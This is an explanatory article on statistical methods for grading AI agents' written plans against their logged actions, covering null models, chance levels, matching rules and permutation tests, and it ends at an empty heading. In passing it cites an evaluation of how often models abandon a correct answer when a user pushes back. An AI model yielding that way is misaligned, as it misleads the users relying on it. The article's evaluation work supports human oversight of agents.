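# Null models and chance agreement when grading AI plan predictions against execution traces

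## What it means to grade a plan against an execution trace

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model act on files, websites and other programs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans towards a goal, work through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. The model itself only produces text. The software, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaffolding, connects it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. In a typical loop, the model writes an action, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result before writing the next action.

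Many agents write a plan before they begin. The plan is ordinary text and can be short. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) gives the example "I'll read the config, then update the handler, then run the tests". The execution trace is the time-ordered record of the actions the agent then took. The scaffolding logs each action as it happens, so a grader can compare the plan with a record the agent didn't write. A plan prediction is a statement in the plan that a given kind of step will occur, possibly at a given place in the order. The example plan contains three. A matching rule decides whether the trace fulfils each prediction, and the raw agreement is the share of predictions it counts as fulfilled.

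Such a score is useful to someone supervising an agent, because if plans predict actions well, the supervisor can read the plan and stop a bad course of action before it starts. But agents do much the same things on most tasks of a given kind, so a plan can be nearly right while containing nothing specific to the task. Raw agreement doesn't show how much of the score comes from these common actions.

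Raw agreement also doesn't measure the quality of the plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates plan adherence (whether the actions follow the plan) from plan quality (whether the plan suits the goal), and a poor plan can match the trace at every step. An agent that departs from its plan hasn't necessarily failed, either. In 2,646 real coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no association between the distance from plan to trace and whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35).

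### From prose to a list of steps

Prose can't be compared directly with logged actions, so researchers sort both into a small set of shared action types. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used six: reading, writing, executing, using the network, orchestrating (task lists and helper agents) and other. For plan text, they took the agent's visible reasoning, plus every message that came before the last action and contained planning language such as a numbered list or "let me". They used a small language model to split this text into single intended actions, in the agent's order, and then used word cues to assign each one a type. They classified the logged actions directly from the tool name and command.

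The splitting stage introduces errors. When the two researchers checked 50 passages by hand, 33 of the 171 steps on the model's list did not appear in the agent's text. Some of these came from the agent's description of a fix, which the model had misclassified as a statement of what the agent would do next.

It is not always clear which text is the plan. In 535 sessions the agent had both filled in a structured task list and described its intentions in prose, and the two overlapped weakly, at 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task list usually came early and followed the user's request. The prose usually came after the agent had looked at some code, and it covered only the next few steps. Predictions in the prose are probably easier to get right, because the agent has already seen part of the task. A grader therefore needs to decide in advance which text counts as the plan and when the agent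 must have written it.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) prints several plans beside the actions that followed. One comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent moves through by typing commands. The plan has six steps: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, put the mug in it. The trace has seven actions because the agent visited two countertops before it picked up the mug. The plan also uses "sink" and "put" where the log uses "sinkbasin" and "move". Oota and colleagues' comparison program first drops any plan text that names no action, then pairs each remaining step with an action by its intent and target. It also allows extra actions between the planned ones, which a stricter matching rule would not.

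### Plans an agent writes and plans it receives

The agent wrote the plans discussed so far, but developers often supply one in the model's standing instructions. A score against a supplied plan measures something different from a score against the agent's own. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair faults in real software projects. The standard instructions tell the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, patch it and validate the patch. The study gave each phase a letter and turned every run into a string of letters. A newly written test counted as reproduction if the agent ran it before editing the program and as validation if the agent ran it afterwards.

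When the instructions supply the plan, a high score indicates that the agent complied or that its habits happen to match the instructions. Every task comes with the same four phases, so the plan cannot contain anything specific to one task. A plan that the agent writes for itself can include such details, and only this kind of plan contains predictions in the sense used here.

Even a plan the agent wrote itself may steer what the agent does, because it stays in the text that the model works from. There is some evidence that supplied plans have this effect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps, compliance rose for one of the four models they tested and held about steady for the others. Agreement is informative only where the agent could have done something different. In the extreme case, the agent's software dispatches the planned steps in the planned order,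 so the order is guaranteed to match. Oota and colleagues built some agents of this kind and left them out of their order check for that reason.

### A small example

In this invented example, an agent repairs software using five kinds of step: S (search the code), R (reproduce the fault), E (edit), T (run tests) and D (read documentation). For each of four tasks, it writes a four-step plan and then takes four steps.

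| Task | Plan | Trace | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S R E T | S R E T | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | S E T D | S E T T | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | D S E T | D S E T | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | S R E T | S E E T | 3 of 4 |

A prediction counts as a match only if the same letter appears at the same position in the trace, which is the strictest rule available. By this rule, 14 of the 16 predictions match, so the raw agreement is 0.875.

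Much of the 0.875 comes from positions where almost any plan for repairing code would have matched. All four traces end in a test, including the trace for task 2, where the plan put documentation last. A person who wrote T in fourth position every time, without looking at the plans or tasks, would be right all four times, while the plans were right three times. Three of the four traces also start with a search, and three have an edit in third position.

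Unusual predictions are more informative. For task 3, the plan put documentation first, which the agent doesn't usually do, and the agent did read documentation first. The agent wrote the same plan for tasks 1 and 4 but reproduced the fault only in task 1. Under raw agreement, correctly predicting the D in task 3 counts as much as correctly predicting one more T at the end.

Real agents have habits of this kind. When Liu and colleagues removed the entire plan from the instructions, most runs with one of the models they tested, Devstral-small, still went through the four standard phases in the standard order, with some other steps in between. A grader who compared those runs with the standard plan would have found a good match, even though the agent had never received that plan.

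The same doubt applies to figures from real sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps, so roughly 72% appeared somewhere in the log. But the median session had six planned steps and 59 actions, with only six types to sort them into. A plan from an unrelated session might have matched the log nearly as well, and without that comparison the 72% is hard to interpret.

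### Null models, chance level and the corrected score

The comparison requires a null model, which is a way of producing plans or predictions without the information under test. A good null keeps as much else as possible. For instance, to test whether plans contain anything about their tasks, one would keep the plans' length, vocabulary and author, and break only the link between plan and task. The chance level is the average agreement a null model achieves under the same matching rule as the real plans. The word "chance" is slightly misleading, because most useful nulls are far from random.

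The corrected score then puts the real plans on a scale that starts at the chance level:

corrected score = (raw agreement − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The numerator is the gain over the null, and the denominator is the largest possible gain. A corrected score of 1 means that every prediction matched the trace. A score of 0 means that the plans matched as often as the null did, however high the raw agreement was. A negative score means that they matched less often than the null.

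In the example, the corrected score for the same plans and traces depends on the chance level. Letters drawn at random from the five would match one time in five, so the chance level would be 0.2 and the corrected score would be (0.875 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.84. That null is too easy to beat, since no one supposes that agents act at random. Against a null that matched 12 of the 16 positions, the score falls to 0.5. It is 0 against a null that matched 14 and −1 against one that matched 15.

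A high chance level also makes the corrected score more sensitive to each match. One more match out of 16 adds about 0.08 to the score at a chance level of 0.2, but 0.25 at a chance level of 0.75. If the chance level is 1, the formula is undefined. A score of 1 is not always achievable, because an agent that varies from run to run will sometimes depart from even the best possible prediction.

The formula comes from older research on agreement between human observers, where its best-known version is Cohen's kappa. Kappa calculates the chance level from how often each observer uses each label. The correction can be large. When Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge whether 100 traces had kept to their plans, the two agreed on 71% of them, but their kappa was only 0.35, which implies a chance level of about 55%.

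### Which question a null settles

A corrected score is meaningful only relative to its null model. Null models differ in the information they leave out, so a score above 0 supports a different claim under each one.

| Does the plan beat knowledge of ... | Example of a null | A score above 0 suggests that the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| agents in general? | one generic plan for any agent on any job | something more specific than how agents usually work |
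| this kind of task? | a standard plan for repairing code | something about this task or this agent |
| this task? | a plan that another model wrote for the same task | something particular to this agent |
| this agent? | the agent's own plans for other tasks | something about the task in hand |

Plans can pass one of these tests and fail another. The clearest example comes from a related study in which models forecast how often they would behave in certain ways, rather than writing step-by-step plans. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured the behaviour of twelve models on nine evaluations, including one of how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back. They showed each model the exact test questions and asked it to predict its own rates. The predictions correlated with the measured behaviour at 0.24, which on its own would look like modest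 self-knowledge. But when the models were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", their answers correlated at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.35. The models had some idea of how AI systems behave, but nothing in these figures suggests that they knew more about themselves in particular.

A plan may also fail to beat a demanding null because little of the behaviour is specific to one model. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation in behaviour was model-specific. The share ranged from about 0.04 on a test of factual capability, where the models mostly found the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 on evaluations of whether agents keep to a policy. When agents all act alike, a plan cannot show knowledge of one agent in particular, so a corrected score near 0 is expected when the null is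 another model's plan.

Oota and colleagues applied the last kind of null in the table, again to something other than single steps. Their agents chose one of four planning styles for each task, and the study tested whether those choices suited the tasks. The null kept how often each model picked each style but shuffled which task got which style. For every pairing of model and benchmark, the success rate of the real choices fell inside the range that covered 95% of 5,000 shuffles. The models preferred some styles over others, but there was no reliable sign that they fitted the style to the task.

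## How the matching rule sets the chance level

The grader must choose a matching rule before a null model's chance level can be calculated. A looser rule lets both real and random plans match more often, but the match rate for random plans can rise further because it starts lower.

The table shows the effect for the repair agent from the invented example, whose four plans are graded against its four traces under five rules. A null plan is four letters, each picked at random from the five, and the chance level is the average score over all 625 such plans.

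| Matching rule | Raw agreement | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in order, or the plan scores nothing | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Same position, counting only up to the first miss | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Same position | 0.875 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Same order, extra actions allowed | 0.875 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Anywhere in the trace | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The raw agreement is the same in the last three rows, but the chance level more than triples. Under the loosest rule, a random plan gets 70% of its steps right because each trace contains three or four of the five letters.

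Most of these rules come from tests of tool use, where a grader compares an agent's run with a reference sequence from an expert. *Earth-Agent* (2025), a test for agents that analyse Earth observations, defines a strict, an ordered and an order-free rule, and *GeoAgentBench* (2026) uses the same three for spatial analysis. Neither grades an agent's own plan, but the chance level is calculated the same way when a plan replaces the reference.

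### The same step at the same position

The strictest rules compare the first planned step with the first action, the second with the second, and so on. The chance of a match at one position is how often the null plan names an action type there times how often the agent takes it there, summed over all types. If the null picks evenly among k types, this chance is 1/k, regardless of what the agent does or how long the trace is. The chance is higher when the null and the agent favor the same types. If both choose T 60% of the time and each of the other four types 10% of the time, it is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 0.40, compared with 0.20 for a null that picks evenly among the five.

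Earth-Agent and GeoAgentBench use a stricter version that stops counting at the first mismatch. With m planned steps and a probability q of matching each one, a random plan scores (q + q² + … + q^m)/m on average, which is 0.06 for the four-step plans above. An even stricter rule gives credit only when the two sequences are identical. *Agent WARPP* (2025), which measures how well agents keep to a workflow, and *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), a test of tool use, both report such a score. A random four-step plan has a 1 in 625 chance of getting credit under this rule.

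When steps must match by position, a high score is hard to get by luck, but a low score may be only weak evidence that the prediction was wrong. Suppose the plan is S R E T and the agent searches (S) twice, making the trace S S R E T. Only the first step matches by position, although the agent carried out every planned step in order.

The grader also has to decide when two steps count as the same, and this affects the chance level under every rule. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, offers three main settings. The loosest compares only tool names. A stricter one also requires every detail in the reference, such as a file name, to appear in the agent's call, and the strictest allows no extra details. If an agent used five tools equally often on ten equally common files, the probability of a random match would be 0.2 for the tool name alone and 0.02 for the tool and file together.

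### The same order, with extra actions allowed

An ordered rule does not penalize the second search in S S R E T. It usually scores the plan by the longest common subsequence, the longest list of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with any number of other steps in between. Here that list is S R E T, so the plan scores 4 of 4. If the agent had edited before it reproduced the fault, the trace would be S E R T, the longest shared list would have three steps (S R T or S E T), and the plan would score 3 of 4. Agent WARPP scores tool calls this way.

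A program can find the length of the longest common subsequence by filling in a grid (Bundschuh, 2001, *High precision simulations of the longest common subsequence problem*). The cell in row i and column j holds the length for the first i planned steps and the first j actions. Its value is the largest of three numbers: the value of the cell above, the value of the cell to the left, and the value of the cell diagonally above and to the left, with one added to this third number if planned step i matches action j. The bottom-right cell holds the length for the whole plan and the whole trace.

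Random sequences score surprisingly well under this rule. In the 1970s Václav Chvátal and David Sankoff proved that for two long random sequences of equal length, the longest common subsequence tends to cover a fixed share of each. These shares, called the Chvátal–Sankoff constants, depend only on the number of different letters. Mathematicians have bounds for them but not exact values. For two letters, *Improved Lower Bounds on the Expected Length of Longest Common Subsequences* (Heineman, Miller and colleagues, 2024) proves that the constant is at least 0.7926, and *Expected Length of the Longest Common Subsequence of Multiple Strings* (Li, Ren and Wen, 2025) lists 0.8263 as the best upper bound. The estimates in the last column below come from Bundschuh's simulations.

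| Equally common action types | Chance level, same position | Chance level, same order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.40 |

Using finer action types lowers the chance level less under this rule than under the position rule. Li and colleagues note that the constant approaches 2/√k when the number of types k is large. Quadrupling the types then only halves the chance level, whereas under the position rule it cuts the chance level to a quarter.

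Plans are short, and for short sequences of equal length the chance level is below the constant. With two letters and two steps, it is 0.56 rather than 0.81. But traces are usually longer than plans, which raises the chance level again. *Discovering Episodes with Compact Minimal Windows* (2019), a study of finding patterns in event logs, illustrates this with the pattern "a, later followed by b" in two sequences. In one, b always comes directly after a, while in the other, different letters often separate them. Every stretch of six or more letters contains the pattern in both sequences, so counting such stretches cannot tell them apart.

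The probability that a random trace contains a whole plan in order has an exact formula. A grader can check for the plan by reading through the trace and looking for the first planned step, then the second, and so on. If all k types are equally likely, each action has a 1/k chance of being the next step needed. The probability that a random trace of L actions contains the whole m-step plan is therefore the probability of at least m successes in L independent tries, each with a 1/k chance of success. This probability doesn't depend on which steps the plan names, so T T T T is as likely to appear as S R E T. This agrees with a known result, used in *Improved Bounds for Codes Correcting Insertions and Deletions* (2021), that the number of longer sequences containing a given word in order does not depend on which letters make up the word.

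If each action in a trace is equally likely to be any of six types, the probability that the trace contains a given six-step plan in order, with gaps allowed, is 0.008 for 12 actions, 0.20 for 24, 0.57 for 36 and 0.94 for 59. The median coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data has 59 actions and six types. Real agents use some types far more than others, so 0.94 is only an illustration, but finding a six-step plan in order in such a log would be very weak evidence that the agent followed it.

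A grader can make the ordered rule stricter by limiting the gaps between matched steps. Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, square the length of the longest unbroken run that two action sequences share and divide by the product of the sequences' lengths. They use the score to choose example plans for a model's prompt. If the plan is S R E T and the trace is S R D E T, the longest unbroken run has two steps and the score is 4/20, or 0.20. The ordinary ordered rule gives 1. Long unbroken runs rarely arise by chance, but a single extra action can lower this score sharply, much as it does under the position rule.

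A grader can also keep the loose rule and test whether the match is better than chance would produce. *Simulations, Computations, and Statistics for Longest Common Subsequences* (2017) simulates random pairs of sequences to measure how much the length of the longest common subsequence varies, and uses the result to build a significance test. *Significance of Episodes Based on Minimal Windows* (2019) calculates how long the shortest stretches containing a pattern would be if each event occurred independently at its usual rate. By that standard, six planned steps within eight actions would be much stronger evidence than the same six spread over 59.

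### Anywhere in the trace

The order-free rule counts a prediction as fulfilled if the step occurs at any point. Let q be the probability that any one action fits the prediction, and L the number of actions. One action fails to fit with probability 1 − q. If the actions are independent, all L fail with probability (1 − q)^L, so at least one fits with probability

chance level = 1 − (1 − q)^L

An action that makes up only 5% of an agent's steps (q = 0.05) appears by chance in 23% of traces with 5 actions, 64% of traces with 20, and 95% of traces with 59. Predicting that the action will appear can therefore be fairly informative for a short task but nearly worthless for a long one.

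Vague predictions raise q. Suppose a plan says "check the documentation, the settings or the change history" instead of naming just one, and each accounts for 5% of actions. Any of the three fulfils the prediction, so q is 0.15, and the chance level rises to 0.56 for 5 actions and 0.96 for 20. An agent that wrote vaguer plans would get higher raw agreement without predicting its actions any better. The corrected score removes this advantage only if the null predictions are equally vague.

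The formula tends to overstate the chance level for real agents because their actions are not independent. Suppose an action makes up 10% of steps on half the tasks and never occurs on the other half. Its average rate is 0.05, so the formula gives a random prediction of it a 64% chance of success on a 20-action task, but the actual chance is 44%. Actions that come in bursts have a similar effect, because many occurrences fall in the same few traces. The formula is useful for seeing how a rule behaves, but grading null plans against the real traces is a safer way to correct an actual score.

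The chance level also depends on how the matching rule treats repeated steps. Earth-Agent's order-free rule ignores duplicates, so one test run in the trace matches all three tests in a plan that lists three. AuditKIT pairs each planned call with at most one actual call, so the third planned test needs a third actual test. If tests make up 20% of actions and the trace has 5 actions, the probability of at least one test is 0.67, of at least two 0.26, and of at least three 0.06. Averaged over the three planned tests, the chance level is 0.67 under Earth-Agent's rule and 0.33 under AuditKIT's.

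The pairing has to consider all the steps together. Say a plan lists "run a test" and "run the parser test", and the agent runs the parser test followed by some other test. A program that matched each prediction to the first action that fits would pair the general prediction with the parser test and leave the specific one unmatched. AuditKIT avoids this by searching for the pairing with the most matches.

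AuditKIT also accepts references with several valid routes and scores the run against the one that fits best. Plans can also have alternatives ("if the test fails, look at the settings; otherwise edit the parser"), and each one adds a chance to match by luck. If a random trace fits a given route with probability 0.2, it fits at least one of three independent routes with probability 0.49, so a fair null model would need as many alternatives as the real plan.

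### Broad phases

Sorting actions into a few broad phases loosens any of these rules, because each phase covers many kinds of action and so has a high q. Liu and colleagues score their repair agents by phase: navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. Their overall score is the geometric mean of three measures.

Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once. If the plan has four phases, an agent that only navigates and patches scores 0.5. Phase fidelity penalises unplanned phases. It is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number that appear in the plan or the trace, so adding one unplanned phase to the four planned ones gives 4/5. Order compliance is the size of the largest set of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the first occurrences,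 listed in plan order, are at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Steps 1, 8 and 10 are in increasing order, so the score is 3/4.

Phase compliance uses an order-free rule, so its chance level rises with trace length. Runs with Devstral-small averaged 179 transitions between actions, while runs with DeepSeek-R1 averaged 21. A phase that made up 5% of actions would appear by chance in about 66% of traces with 21 actions and in practically all traces with 179. Longer traces are also more likely to include unplanned phases, which lower phase fidelity. Devstral-small had high phase compliance but also did a good deal of unplanned work. It may really have followed its plans, but trace length alone would raise phase compliance and lower phase fidelity.

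For order compliance, suppose that all four phases occur and that their first occurrences come in random order. Across the 24 possible orders, the longest increasing subsequence has four phases in one order (the planned one), three in nine, two in thirteen, and one in the exact reverse. Its mean length is (4 + 27 + 26 + 1)/24 = 58/24, or about 2.42 phases. Dividing by four gives a chance level of 0.604.

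That figure drops when phases are missing, because a missing phase can't add to the ordered set but still counts in the denominator. Three phases in random order score 0.5 on average, and two score 0.375. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, DeepSeek-R1's order compliance on the faults it repaired was 0.59 and its phase compliance was 0.61, so nearly all the phases it reached came in the planned order. It lost the other points by skipping phases, though the 0.59 alone would look like random order.

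The labels also fix part of the order, because a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. When all four phases occur, reproduction must therefore come before patching and patching before validation, regardless of what the agent intended. Only navigation's position can vary. The score is 1 if navigation comes first and 0.75 otherwise, so an agent that placed it at random among the four positions would average 0.81. Raising the chance level from 0.604 to 0.81 lowers the corrected score for the example's 3/4 from 0.37 to −0.33, the lowest possible for a run that contains all four phases.

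Partial credit can also hide what a test is meant to measure. Liu and colleagues tried a plan that moved patching ahead of reproduction. Devstral-small still reproduced the fault first, yet its order compliance on the faults it repaired was 0.75, which is exactly the score for carrying out all four phases in the old order.

Broad phases can also dominate a combined score. *AgentLens* (2026) rates coding runs on a 100-point scale by comparing them with a model of each task. Matching the task's specific states counts for 35% of the score, split between a measure that considers order and one that ignores it. The other 65% depends on whether broad phases of work follow each other sensibly and fall in the usual part of the run. An agent with ordinary habits would probably earn much of that 65% on any task.

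### When every planned step must match

Oota and colleagues use an ordered rule without partial credit. Their verifier, the program that compared the mug plan with its trace, accepts a run only if it can match every scorable step of the plan to an action in the declared order. Human judges agreed with its verdicts about as well as they agreed with each other.

The agents in this part of the study could see their plan, but the software did not force them to follow it. The share of runs that preserved the plan ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena, a set of web tasks. The share was generally lower for longer plans, and Oota and colleagues conclude that agents deviate more as plans get longer.

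Under an all-steps rule, the pass rate falls as plans get longer, even if agents follow long plans as faithfully as short ones. If each step matches independently with probability r, an m-step plan passes with probability r^m. When the agent misses one step in ten on average (r = 0.9), 66% of four-step plans pass, 43% of eight-step plans and 28% of twelve-step plans.

The next table converts the published percentages for one model, Qwen3.6-35B, back into a rate per step. The figure in brackets is the constant rate r that would give the observed percentage, assuming typical lengths of 4.5, 6.5 and 9 steps for the three groups.

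| Benchmark | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 36.5% (0.80) | 9.5% (0.70) | 1.2% (0.61) |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 31.5% (0.77) | 17.9% (0.77) | 8.6% (0.76) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 22.3% (0.72) | 13.6% (0.74) | 5.9% (0.73) |
| WebArena (websites) | 59.1% (0.89) | 39.7% (0.87) | 18.4% (0.83) |

On Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, the rate per step hardly changes. The share of preserved plans falls by about three quarters, and a constant rate per step accounts for nearly all of that drop. On WebArena, the rate falls slightly. ALFWorld is the only benchmark where the share declines much more steeply than a constant rate would produce.

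Even there, drift is only one explanation. The study capped every run at 24 actions, so an agent with a long plan could run out of actions before it finished. Long plans also often differed in kind from short ones. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B preserved 4.6% of its hierarchical plans, which divide a task into subgoals and averaged 9.1 steps, and 30.5% of its sequential plans, which averaged 5.0 steps. The other models' results are less regular in places. DeepSeek-V4 on SWE-bench Verified preserved 15.5% of plans with 6–7 steps and 21.2% of those with 8–10, but the second figure varied widely between repeated runs.

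Random plans show the same decline. With six equally common action types and a trace of 24 actions, a random plan passes the all-steps rule 58% of the time if it has four steps, 20% if it has six and 4% if it has eight. Correcting all plans with a single chance level would favour the short ones, so each length needs its own null model.

A steady rate per step doesn't rule out drift either. Plans are easier to follow on some tasks than on others, and the long plans that survive come disproportionately from the easy tasks. This makes the calculated rate rise with plan length, and a real decline could cancel the rise. A more direct test would be to score each step separately, compare early and late steps in plans of the same length, and check whether the match rate falls more than it does in null plans.

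## Shuffled plans taken from other tasks

A shuffled plan is harder to beat than random letters. It is a real plan that the agent wrote for one task, and the grader compares it with the trace of another task.

To find the chance level, the grader keeps every plan and every trace as it is, pairs each plan with the trace of a different task, applies the same matching rule as before, and averages the scores. If a(i, j) is the share of predictions in plan i that trace j fulfils, and there are n tasks, then

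raw agreement = average of a(i, i) over the n tasks

chance level = average of a(i, j) over the n(n − 1) pairs in which i and j differ

A set of 500 tasks has 249,500 mismatched pairs, and a program can grade all of them if the matching is automatic. If people or a language model judge the matches, a random sample of pairs is enough. Whoever runs the evaluation should mix the sampled pairs with real ones so that the judges can't tell which is which.

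Shuffled plans are real plans written for other tasks, so they have the same length, wording, step order and vagueness as real plans. Vague wording therefore gives plans matched to their own tasks no advantage over shuffled ones. Shuffling also leaves the traces intact, including bursts of actions, which formulas that assume independent actions ignore.

Shuffling breaks only the link between plan and task. The agent could have matched its plan to the task using the wording of the request, a file it had already read, or knowledge of how it usually handles such tasks. A corrected score above 0 doesn't show which of these it used.

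In the repair agent example, each plan can be graded against all four traces. The table gives the number of matches out of four when steps must match by position.

| | Trace 1: S R E T | Trace 2: S E T T | Trace 3: D S E T | Trace 4: S E E T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: S R E T | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Plan 2: S E T D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Plan 3: D S E T | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Plan 4: S R E T | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

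The real pairs, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, score 14 of 16, or 0.875. The 12 mismatched pairs score 23 of 48, so the chance level is 0.479 and the corrected score is (0.875 − 0.479) / (1 − 0.479), or 0.76. The corrected score against random letters was 0.84.

Splitting the same counts by position shows where the plans beat the null.

| Position in the plan | Matches with own trace | Matches with other traces | Gain |
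|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 12 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 12 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 12 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 0 |

The fourth position doesn't help distinguish the right plan from one borrowed from another task, because both predict the final test equally well. No borrowed plan matches the D at the start of trace 3.

The correction is much larger if the rule requires only the same order and allows extra actions. Raw agreement is still 0.875, but all four plans and all four traces contain S, E and T in that order, so any plan matches any trace on at least three steps. The mismatched pairs match on 37 of 48 steps, or 0.771, and the corrected score falls to 5/11, or 0.45. Random letters don't reproduce the routine that all the plans share, so they gave a chance level of only 0.42 under this rule and a corrected score of 0.78.

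### Testing whether the pairing matters

With only four tasks, a score of 0.76 could be luck. A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a score that high. There are 24 ways to assign four plans to four traces, and if the plans contain no information about their tasks, the real pairing is no more likely to have a high total than any other. The grader computes the total for all 24 and counts how many have at least the observed 14 matches.

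Two of them do: the real pairing, and the one that swaps plans 1 and 4, which are identical. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083. The next best pairings reach 12 matches and the worst reach 7.

No pairing of these plans and traces scores higher than the real one, but the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Four tasks are too few for a conclusive test, because even if all four plans were different, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/24, or 0.042. Under the ordered rule, four of the 24 pairings reach 14 matches, for a p-value of 0.167.

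Ten tasks already have more than 3.6 million possible pairings, so for larger sets the grader draws a few thousand at random. Graders commonly count the real pairing as one of the draws, so with 5,000 random pairings the lowest possible p-value is 1/5,001.

The average of the permutations should not serve as the chance level, because a random pairing leaves one plan, on average, with its own trace. In the example, this average is 9.25 matches out of 16, or 0.578, instead of 0.479. The discrepancy equals the gain over the null divided by the number of tasks, so it matters with four tasks but is negligible with 500.

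With thousands of tasks, a corrected score of 0.02 could produce a tiny p-value, so a low p-value also doesn't mean that the plans are very informative. It tests only whether the pairing matters at all. A bootstrap interval better shows how precise the score is.

### Choosing which plans to swap

The grader can swap plans across the whole set of tasks or only between tasks of the same family, and the results can differ a great deal. In an invented set of 50 software repairs and 50 travel bookings, real plans match 80% of the time, plans borrowed from the same family 60%, and plans borrowed from the other family 10%. Shuffling the whole set gives a chance level of 0.35 and a corrected score of 0.69, while shuffling within families gives 0.60 and 0.50.

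The higher score includes credit for knowing that repairs need repair steps and bookings need booking steps. An agent that wrote one fixed plan for every repair and another for every booking, each matching 60% of the time, would score 0.39 when plans are shuffled across the whole set and 0 when they are shuffled within families. To test whether plans contain details of individual tasks, the grader should shuffle within families. The permutation test should also shuffle only within families, because otherwise a low p-value may reflect only the difference between repairs and bookings.

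Families can also be too narrow. Oota and colleagues used 134 tasks from the simulated household ALFWorld, which fall into six types of 17 to 31 tasks each. Of the 17,822 mismatched pairs in the whole set, 2,986 are within a type. That is plenty of pairs, but two tasks of the type "clean an object and put it somewhere" may need the same steps in the same order. A borrowed plan then fits nearly as well as the real one, which leaves little difference for the corrected score to measure.

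Plan length matters because tasks differ in how many steps they need. In the same household set, the expert solutions average 3.8 steps for examining an object under a lamp and 8.7 steps for finding and placing two objects. If each planned step must match a different action, at most four steps of a nine-step plan can match a four-action trace. Conversely, the steps of a short plan are easy to match in a long trace.

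A shuffle that ignores length therefore gives the agent credit for knowing how long a task will take, which is real knowledge but separate from knowing which steps the task needs. To exclude that credit, the grader can take plans of about the same length from tasks whose traces were also about as long.

Task-specific names can also push the chance level towards 0. If a shuffled plan includes the step "open parser.py" and the task it is graded against has no such file, the step fails automatically. The original plans then look highly specific, even if the agent only copied the file name from the request.

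Replacing object names with roles can raise the chance level considerably, as two household plans printed by Oota and colleagues show. One plan cleans a mug and puts it in the coffee machine in six steps. The other takes a pepper shaker from the countertop and puts it in a drawer in five. If object names have to match, each plan has only one step that matches the other's trace, going to the countertop, and the chance level is 2/11, or 0.18. If the mug and the pepper shaker both become "the object" and the coffee machine and the drawer both become "the destination", each plan matches four steps of the other's trace, and the chance level is 8/11, or 0.73. A raw agreement of 0.90 would become a corrected score of 0.88 with names and 0.63 with roles.

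The roles must come from the task description, not the trace. If a role were "the file the agent edited", any prediction of an edit would name the right file by definition. Scoring by role also gives no credit for naming the right file before opening it, which can be a real achievement. The grader can score that separately by counting how often the agent uses a file that its plan named and the request did not.

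### A task-blind null for planning styles

The closest published calculation is by Oota and colleagues, who shuffled planning styles. They tested the choice of style by whether the task succeeded and did not measure whether individual steps matched.

The researchers ran every style on every task, so they knew how each choice would have turned out. A model that ignores the task but keeps its usual preferences should succeed at this rate:

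task-blind success = sum over styles of (share of tasks given that style × success rate of that style on all tasks)

For DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, the sequential style, which revises the plan after each step, solved 63.3% of tasks. The search style, which tries several plans and keeps the best result, solved 91.8%. If a model used the sequential style for 60% of tasks and search for the other 40%, but chose between them without looking at the tasks, its expected success rate would be 0.6 × 0.633 + 0.4 × 0.918, or 74.7%. A higher success rate with the same 60/40 split would be evidence that the model had fitted the style to the task.

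Real success did not reliably exceed task-blind success in any of the ten pairings of model and benchmark. The difference (real minus task-blind) ranged from −0.025 to +0.009, and the three largest differences in magnitude were all negative. With 5,000 shuffles per pairing, the smallest one-sided p-value was 0.094, and after correcting for ten tests, none was below 0.94. The researchers specified this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory.

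The tasks may also have differed little in which style suited them best. Choosing the best of the four styles for each task with hindsight would have solved 95.3% of the ALFWorld tasks for DeepSeek-V4. Running the search style three times, and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded, solved 97.8%. Much of the apparent benefit of picking the right style therefore came from having several attempts. Shuffling plans between tasks cannot reveal a good fit between plans and tasks if all the tasks suit the same plan.

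### Grading a borrowed plan or giving it to the agent

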